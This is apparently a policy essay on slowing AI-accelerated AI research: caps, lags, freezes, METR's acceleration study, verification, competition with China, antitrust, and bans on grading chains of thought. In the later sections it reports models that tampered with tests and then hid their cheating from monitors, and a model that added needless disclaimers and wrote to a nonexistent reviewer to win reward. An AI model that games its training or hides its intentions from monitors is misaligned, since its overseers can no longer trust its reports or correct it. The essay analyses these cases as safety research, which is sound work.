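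| Explosion without a cap | Delay from a 15% share cap, λ = 0.5 | Delay from a 15% share cap, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In 6 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| In 1 year | 9 months | 17 months |
| In 2 years | 15 months | 21 months |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosion by about a year. The simple model gives the same figure if λ is 1 and the explosion would otherwise have come in mid-2027, or if λ is 0.5 and it would have come in mid-2028. Their figure is therefore plausible, but someone who expected the explosion soon and thought extra compute helped only a little would expect about half that delay.

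A fixed cap on research compute delays the explosion far longer than a percentage cap does. With λ at 1, β at 0.5 and compute doubling every year, the explosion comes after 1.3 years with no limit and after 2.6 years if research is capped at 19% of the company's compute as it grows. If the law instead held research compute at 19% of the company's starting total, the explosion would come after 7.3 years.

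A pause also has a weakness, which Calero argues is that extra time matters most in certain critical windows and nobody knows in advance when those will come. A government that pauses too early gains time when it is less useful and learns less about when the window will open. Suppose a company is one year from an explosion, with λ at 1 and compute doubling every year. If it stops all research for a year but keeps buying chips, it restarts with twice the compute and reaches the explosion seven months later. The pause has delayed the explosion by only seven months and shortened the final stretch, when people may most need time to react, by five months. Calero therefore prefers his adjustable caps.

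A delay can still change the outcome if people use it to prepare. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, argued in the Hinton Lectures that companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management to brake hard later. He thinks that if companies took the fastest and easiest route to building AI, the chance of AI systems taking over would be something like a coin flip. If preparation can lower that chance, a year's delay could matter a great deal.

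Larsen and Dean, who doubt that a year is enough, suggest using it to set up a lasting regime, such as the international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They and opponents of a cap disagree partly about what limits safety work. A delay helps directly if safety work needs calendar time, for example to build institutions or negotiate treaties. If it needs better AI models, slowing those models slows safety work too, although Larsen and Dean's example also nearly triples the compute for research that isn't about capabilities.

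### What the model leaves out

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If better software can't make up for a shortage of chips, a compute cap is much more powerful than the formula implies. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on spending and staff at four AI companies. One analysis suggested that companies could easily substitute researchers for compute. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, suggested that they could hardly do so at all.

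The model also has no upper limit on software quality, but a chip can do only so much useful work, however good its software. If that limit is close, growth would level off before it became dramatic. On the other hand, the model could understate growth, because it leaves out the possibility that better AI helps a company get more compute by designing better chips or earning more money. And it assumes that AI does all the research, when people still do a good deal of it.

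Estimates of λ and β vary too much to settle whether an explosion would happen. Most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β, which is easier to infer from past progress than either number alone. The ratio is roughly how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles, and an explosion requires a ratio above 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

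The ratio varies even more across other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) implies a ratio of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. Despite the high ratio, progress in chips never became runaway growth, because people were doing the research and better chips did not supply many more researchers. Even a precise ratio would not show how well a cap works, because the delay depends on λ itself. Both rows of the first table have a ratio of 2, yet the same cap stretches the wait in one nearly twice as much as in the other.

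*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the rival assumption that better algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments. It concludes that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, also grows half as fast. This assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If it is right, a one-off cut in the research share causes a one-off delay, but a fixed limit on research compute would eventually bring progress almost to a halt.

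### Caps compared with lags and freezes

A deployment lag or a freeze leaves the amount of research alone and changes which AI models may do it. In the growth model, that makes them different in kind from a cap:

| Rule | What does the research | If λ is larger than β |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | The newest AI | Growth runs away |
| Share cap | The newest AI, on fewer chips | Growth runs away later |
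| Deployment lag | AI older than a set age | Growth speeds up with each generation but can't become infinite on any date |
| Freeze | AI at or below a fixed level | Growth slows unless compute increases |
| Ban on AI in AI research | People | Growth slows unless people's effort increases |

A lag rules out an infinite rate of progress because the AI doing the research can't improve during the wait, but progress can still be extremely fast. Once the process is well under way, each wait produces roughly λ/β times as many doublings in quality as the one before. If that ratio is 2, the number of doublings per wait doubles each time. The length of the wait matters a great deal because it limits how many generations a company can fit into a year.

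If a generation means an AI model that helps build its successor, Anthropic's 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait, the shorter one in Amodei's outline, allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. The nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggests allows one or sometimes two. If each generation were 10% better than the last, 26 generations would make a company's AI about 12 times as good in a year, and four would make it 46% better.

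A 14-day wait before each new model can help with research would allow up to 26 generations a year, more than companies now produce, so it would rarely limit the number of generations. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026, or about one every six weeks. A two-week wait would fit between them, though the company would still lose two weeks of each new model's help. Under a 90-day wait, the July model could not have helped with research until October, by which time Anthropic had finished the next model and perhaps the one after that.

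A lag does little while people still do most of the research, because it removes only the latest improvement in their tools, but it matters more as AI takes over. Consistent with this, Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of most office work by about four. A cap works from the first day, whoever does the research. But it takes chips from projects that people design and direct as well as from those that AI agents run by themselves, while a lag doesn't restrict the human projects.

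The rule must also apply inside the company. As ChinaTalk points out, when companies hold new models back from the public for safety tests but keep building, capabilities grow as fast as before. A company can use its models internally to speed up its own AI research without selling anything.

A freeze stops the feedback from getting stronger, but it doesn't stop progress. If λ were twice β and compute doubled every year, software quality under a freeze would eventually double twice a year. A freeze also preserves the help AI already gives, so a company that had doubled its pace with AI would keep most of that advantage for some time. Ending the feedback and slowing research would take both a freeze and a fixed cap. Blocking all internal use of new models would be simpler, but safety researchers would also lose the newest tools unless the law exempted them.

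### Is the feedback already happening?

The best public evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

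METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the measured speed-up isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its rivals do.

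METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that figure is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's own reasons for doubt. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look too fast by comparison. The index could instead understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

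Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some METR staff also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

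Ball objects that METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic's engineers also use compute to run AI models that write code, design experiments and produce training data, and companies have increased that kind of compute enormously since the period METR used for comparison. A fixed limit on the chips that run these models would remove the cause of the acceleration if it comes from using ever more chips, but would only slow the acceleration if it comes from the models getting better.

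Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. It had also discounted a similar survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the small sample and the way the questions were framed (METR, 2026). A large gain for individuals can also mean only a modest gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, such as waiting for training runs to finish, the whole job is only about twice as fast.

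Controlled experiments would be better evidence than surveys, but they now probably err in the other direction, by underestimating how much AI helps. In METR (2026), software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Developers increasingly expected AI to help a great deal, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was likely a lower bound.

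Anthropic's position changed during the year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ball reports that Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically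 accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the study as a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. He also notes that the acceleration is hard to see without the unreleased models. Anthropic published speed-up estimates of at least 1.5 times in September and about 1.7 times later in the autumn, and METR's figure is 1.9. Three overlapping estimates from a few weeks are not enough to show that the speed-up is growing, and part of the last increase comes from METR's inclusion of newer internal models.

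Even a firm doubling would not show that λ is larger than β. It would show only that AI helps people do research faster, which has been true to some degree for years. A one-time acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, but attributed it to reasoning models. In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities.

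### How to find out

To estimate λ/β, researchers would need a company's records of the effort that went into its software, including the work of AI agents, and of how much the software improved. They could measure improvement by the compute needed to reach a fixed score on secret tests. If each doubling in quality takes less total effort than the last, measured by the compute that AI researchers use, the feedback is strong. If each takes more, the company needs ever more chips to keep up its pace, and a cap has much more effect. The compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose would supply half of this record.

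A company could measure λ separately by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress. It could measure how much newer AI helps by randomly assigning some projects to the latest model and others to a model six months older. If the two groups advance at the same speed, a deployment lag would have little effect on the pace of research. Companies already know much of this informally, but none has published such an experiment.

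Counting discoveries would avoid the weaknesses of test scores. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of new results in hacking, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI has increased the rate of discovery. But AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so a public count for AI research would miss the discoveries that matter most. Test scores are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

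Epoch AI instead fits steady and accelerating trends to past data and tests which better predicts held-out data. If λ is larger than β, the accelerating trend should eventually predict better, but the two look much alike at first. In the example with a first doubling of 7.6 months, an observer who needed three doublings to be confident would wait nearly 17 months, and the explosion would then be about nine months away.

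## Can compliance be checked, and will the activity move to rivals?

Only the companies hold the records that would show how much AI speeds up AI research and whether a company is obeying a limit on it. A government enforcing a cap or a ban must either get access to those records or find other evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union tried both a ban and a cap during the Cold War, and they faced a harder version of this problem because each had to check weapons that the other kept secret.

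### A banned missile and a counted warhead

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty allowed none after that, so finding even one would reveal a violation.

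The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) limited the number of longer-range weapons instead. The first, from 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and Scher and colleagues note that each side had to give up more than 4,000 warheads. New START later lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads. An inspector who saw a single warhead learned almost nothing about compliance, because it could be one of the legal ones.

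| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No ground-launched missiles in the banned range | At most 1,550 deployed warheads |
| In force | 1988 to 2019 | 2011 to 2026 |
| On-site inspections | Up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, later 10; none after 2001 | Up to 18 a year; 328 in all, none after March 2020 |
| What inspectors looked for | Any banned missile | Whether the weapons matched the declared numbers |

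Counting worked because long-range missiles are large, expensive and few. Under New START, each had a unique identifying number, and the two governments exchanged complete lists every six months. They also notified each other when missiles moved, sending more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. An inspector could pick one missile at a base and count its warheads, so inspectors could detect cheating without checking every missile. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If inspectors checked one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding an overloaded one within a year and an 88% chance within two.

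Checking the ban also required counting, because nobody would have known when the total reached zero unless each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. American inspectors also stayed outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, because it still made a legal missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned missile. They could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

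The INF Treaty and New START both weakened once inspections stopped. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile in the range banned by the INF Treaty. Russia later replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty was a total ban, but it defined the banned missiles by range, so the two governments still ended up arguing over whether a missile could fly 500 kilometres. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, which left each side less sure how many nuclear weapons the other had deployed.

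The arms-control record doesn't show that bans are easier to verify than caps. Finding a single missile was clearer evidence of a violation under the INF Treaty's ban, but New START's cap could tolerate small errors because one extra warhead among 1,550 changes little. Both approaches worked while inspectors could visit and the weapons were easy to recognise. AI chips are also easy to recognise, so a limit on how many a country owns would be fairly easy to check. A cap on capabilities research would be harder to check because it limits how companies use their chips, and the same chip can both serve customers and train models.

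### What a company logs and an auditor checks

Larsen and Dean propose checking compliance through verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular public accounts of how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor. The company would log four kinds of job: research, serving customers, its own use of its models, and monitoring. The log would record the code, data and users of each research job. It would also link each internal use of a model to any research jobs the model launched, and each monitoring program to the work it monitored. The company would keep the text of exchanges with its models, except for customers who have asked it to store nothing.

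The company would then classify the jobs and estimate how much compute was idle, including spare machines and new racks that had not yet started work. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor must determine whether the chips it can see did what the company claims, and whether there are any other chips. The main weakness of every scheme of this kind is work that a company does not declare or puts in the wrong category.

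Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get round it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this is an estimate for an unproven system. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. With compute doubling every year, a true 15% share would keep research below its old level for about 2.1 years, and a 21% share for about 1.6, so the cap would still work, but for about a quarter less time.

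The same error weakens a ban more when the banned practice needs less compute. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At a company with a million chips, a 6% error would be 60,000 chips, too few to repeat that run in the same time. An auditor could therefore enforce a ban on the largest training runs even with imperfect records, but could not use the totals to enforce a ban on a practice that takes 1% of a company's compute.

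### Why other rules need the same records

Larsen and Dean think that even rules unrelated to compute require an account of a company's compute, and Lifland extends this to nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off. To check a deployment lag, an auditor must account for all the company's chips and confirm that none is running a model that is too new. To check a rule that requires approval before large training runs, the auditor must likewise confirm that no unapproved run is under way in another data centre.

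Lifland is right that each of these rules requires a complete inventory. But not all of them require sorting research into capabilities work and everything else, which is the most disputed part of the system. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, an auditor needs to know the size of each run but not its purpose. To enforce a lag, the auditor needs to know which model did the work and whether the work was AI research, but doesn't have to divide mixed projects between safety and capabilities. A freeze or a lag would therefore require fewer judgements than a compute cap, though the cap could tolerate more mistakes.

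The most drastic rule may be the easiest to audit. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Any other use of that compute would be a breach, just as any intermediate-range missile breached the INF Treaty after 1991. The group also thinks severe penalties, combined with interviews and whistleblower protection, might be enough to enforce an ordinary limit, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies with the access of a privileged employee.

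Companies will resist showing outsiders their code and their customers' data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way around this. Devices on the network would record evidence of what ran on the chips. The company would keep these records and give the inspector only their digital fingerprints, which would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The inspector would later pick some records at random, and the company would have to produce the originals in a secure environment. Like the inspector who chose one missile at a base, this inspector would learn a great deal from a small sample. Fithian says that the tools for checking chip use are still in development and will take time to become reliable.

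### Practices that leave little trace

Some practices use hardly any extra compute, so logs of GPU-hours would not reveal them. One example is scoring a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, as well as its final answer. The model could then learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make monitoring that reasoning much less useful. A training run that does this could use the same chips for the same number of weeks as one that scores only the final answer, so an auditor would have to read the training code or question the people who wrote it.

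Engineers may eventually make a rule on training signals checkable. *Amodo's AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification tools might confirm, including that training is following an agreed set of code and data, and that the model doing AI research inside a company has passed certain tests. Without such tools, the rule depends on embedded auditors, whistleblowers and the honesty of staff.

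This favours a ban over a percentage cap. Under a ban, any confirmed case would be a breach, whereas an auditor enforcing a cap would need to find every case and add them up. But a ban on the practice would catch fewer violators than a ban on enormous training runs, and rivals would find it harder to believe a company's promise to obey it.

### A treaty that limits both chips and research

The most detailed draft agreement between countries is in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Scher and colleagues. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also prohibit research that would make general AI models more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

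The first half works much like START. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a facility it had declared to the other members. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many.) Each country would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve, in writing and on site, each training run between the two thresholds.

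Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as about 10,000 chips, because of their size and electricity use. For smaller ones, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and police work. Monitors could also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)* finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment.

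The research ban exists because better methods let developers build more capable models within any fixed limit on compute, and the gains are sometimes sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about seven. Officials can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the draft would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the right skills. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

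History gives some reason to doubt the research half. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Satellites had not revealed the programme, and Western governments learned how large it was mainly from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989, about 17 years after the convention was signed. AI researchers move between companies and talk to each other far more than Soviet weapons scientists did, so an American company would find such a secret harder to keep, though a government might not find it harder.

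Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections under the draft could leak secrets and that officials could misuse the power to track researchers. They also accept that precedents show only that such mechanisms are possible, not that they will work. The political will, they concede, does not yet exist.

Another proposal would replace much of the checking with changes to hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a pause of about ten years in making chips that can train new models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models, though inspectors would still have to monitor older chips in the meantime. Inspectors would gradually move from checking how people use chips to checking which chips exist, the kind of rule they verified for missiles. The proposal would be a ban on training, so it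 would also block safe and useful models.

### Would Chinese developers catch up?

Critics of any American limit say that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tested this claim by examining how much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese developers trail American ones by about six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow them.

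The larger figure draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover about half of that by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also buy older training data cheaply, read about techniques that others have proved, and perhaps steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all this drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader.

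ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research, would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. By contrast, it thinks delaying releases would probably leave the real gap unchanged and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But American companies would keep building in the meantime, so delays would not achieve what supporters of a cap or a ban want.

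A rough calculation supports the first conclusion. If sixteen times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 19% of compute removes about 1.75 doublings, or nearly six months. Without drafting, the lead would then be about seven months. If Chinese companies still recovered half of that by drafting, they would be less than four months behind. This assumes that companies in both countries now devote similar shares of their compute to research and that China adopts no limit of its own.

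Estimates for a complete stop differ more:

| Source | If the United States stopped alone |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | China's nearest company catches up in about six months |
| AI Futures Project | China catches up in about a year |

The AI Futures Project starts from a similar lead of four to eight months but adds the time China would lose with nobody to follow. That seems the better assumption, since a Chinese company can't distil a model that nobody has built. The total is still short, and Scher and colleagues conclude that only an agreement covering all countries can hold for long.

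The evidence on distillation is limited. It relies partly on experiments by one Chinese company, DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk's author used judgement to add two months to the measured gap because American companies hold back their best models. American companies are also getting better at blocking distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If these measures keep working, the American lead should grow. That would leave more room for limits on inputs, and delaying releases would do less to slow China.

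Anthropic says it would be willing to pause, but it warned in June that a slowdown could put everyone in more danger if it gave the most reckless developers time to catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies are far from able to protect their models from a foreign government's spies, so racing ahead may soon give China the same abilities. A country that slowed its research while improving its security could end up with a larger lead.

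This evidence doesn't distinguish caps from bans, because ChinaTalk treats compute limits and limits on AI research by AI as one scenario. It supports limits that officials can adjust. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and a government could do that by raising a cap or shortening a lag. A permanent ban would rule this out, which would be a problem unless China had accepted the ban too.

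### When companies agree among themselves

A company that slows down alone also loses customers and staff to domestic rivals that don't, so the companies might prefer to agree on a limit. American antitrust law may forbid this, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output.

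A joint promise to stop developing models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 for pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities in tests.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
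| Companies sign a contract to pause when a test finds danger | Considerable |
| Each company hires the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Less, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| A law requires the pause | None |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a dilemma in which the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that competitors made an agreement. A safety defence might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might accept that AI is different, but a company relying on that defence would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

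The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view a promise to slow development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. By that reasoning, a shared cap on capabilities compute is probably the riskiest agreement companies could make under antitrust law. An agreement not to use one hazardous training method might look more like a technical safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. So if companies act without the government, narrow bans on practices are legally safer than caps, provided the banned practice isn't so central that giving it up slows everyone down.

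The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration and asked for views on new ones in 2026. Several groups have proposed ways to reduce the legal risk. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour, a stated protection from enforcement, for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wants agencies to judge coordination on safety testing under the rule of reason.

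A third response, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, would protect collaborations whose members together hold up to 20% of a market, or 25% for research. That would probably not help here, since an agreement that left out most of the leading AI companies would not slow the most advanced AI development. An existing law on cooperative research gives partial protection, but it is designed for companies that do research together, not those that agree to do less of it.

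New guidelines would bind only the federal agencies, so state attorneys general and private companies could still sue. Felstead therefore thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require the pause, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei has asked for something weaker, either government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules. A statute would remove the legal difference between a cap and a ban, because companies could lawfully obey either.

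## AI training practices that companies have barred or only limited

OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted their own training several times in 2026 without a law or an agreement with rivals. They published some of the details, including what each tried to bar completely and what it only limited.

### Letting graders read the chain of thought

In reinforcement learning, the grader is often another AI model, and the company must decide whether it sees the chain of thought or only the final answer. A grader that sees the chain of thought can penalize a model for planning to cheat, but the model may learn to hide its plans instead of abandoning them.

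In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, such as by tampering with the tests. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. When the researchers also penalised thoughts about cheating during training, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

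In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several rival companies and outside institutes gave a general warning about grading a model's chain of thought during training. Training rewards answers that look good, so a model that intends to misbehave learns to keep that intention out of its answers. Its chain of thought may still reveal the intention if training has not graded that too. An automated monitor can then block a suspicious response, replace it with a safer action or send it to a person. The researchers did not think monitoring was enough by itself, because a chain of thought shows only part of what produces an answer.

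OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought away from its automated graders. Pachocki said that the company designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic follows the same rule for the same reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken the rule by accident. OpenAI built a system to detect such breaches, ran it over its past training and found that graders had seen the chain of thought for several released models. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 8% for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

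OpenAI treated the damage from accidentally grading chains of thought as a matter of degree and argued that it was probably very small. Graders that saw the chain of thought gave much the same scores as graders that did not. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour, stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The score was also no different when the company retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, but it did not repeat this test for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also graded chains of thought on purpose in a series of experiments, nearly all with more affected attempts than any released model had, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

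Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry. But even a small share of a very large training run can contain many tokens. The reviewer guesses that the run involved ten trillion. If graders saw the chain of thought in 1.5% of them, and seeing it changed 1% of the scores, which OpenAI's tests could not rule out, then the change affected 1.5 billion tokens. That is plausibly more than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that a model learned to leave out something alarming, such as a wish for power.

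The review also treats the breach as a failure of procedure, however small its effect. A company that can't reliably keep a simple rule will probably break more important ones as it hands more of its work to AI. Anthropic seems to have viewed its own breach this way. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations, gives this as one reason for overhauling the company's training systems, and describes new technical measures to prevent a repeat.

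A percentage limit would be a poor substitute for a ban on letting graders see chains of thought. If a law had let graders see 2% of them, OpenAI's breach would have been legal and Anthropic's illegal, although nobody has shown that Anthropic's did more harm. The risk depends on how much training pressure the model received and what the graders punished, and 2% of a run ten times as large is ten times as much pressure. Companies would also be tempted to use the permitted 2% on the attempts where a model's thoughts were most embarrassing. A ban that requires companies to report accidental breaches and their size would avoid these problems, and OpenAI's detection system suggests that a company can find such breaches in its own records.

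Banning companies from grading a model's chain of thought doesn't guarantee that it will be honest. Companies sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which can pass on bad behavior, and rewarding polished answers can also make the chain of thought more polished. Redwood's reviewer thinks either could matter more than accidental grading, and warns activists and company staff against focusing on it too much.

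OpenAI therefore also measures monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce it meaningfully and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A company could have a smaller model think for longer and get about the same ability with better monitoring, though this would take more computing. OpenAI has published scores for models going back to o3, so outsiders can look for a decline, but it has not said how far the score could fall before it would stop training.

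### The suspensions of 2026

AI models train in environments, each consisting of a task, the tools for doing it, and a grader that scores the result. A flaw in the grader can lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In February, during the training of Mythos Preview, the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

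Other suspensions followed at both companies:

| When (2026) | Who | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | All changes to its main training environments, for about a month | Testing and repair of existing environments | Staff had to certify each repaired environment before reuse |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Other reinforcement learning | Most had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments had not |
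| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models, for up to 11 days | Less capable models, and work without tools | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |

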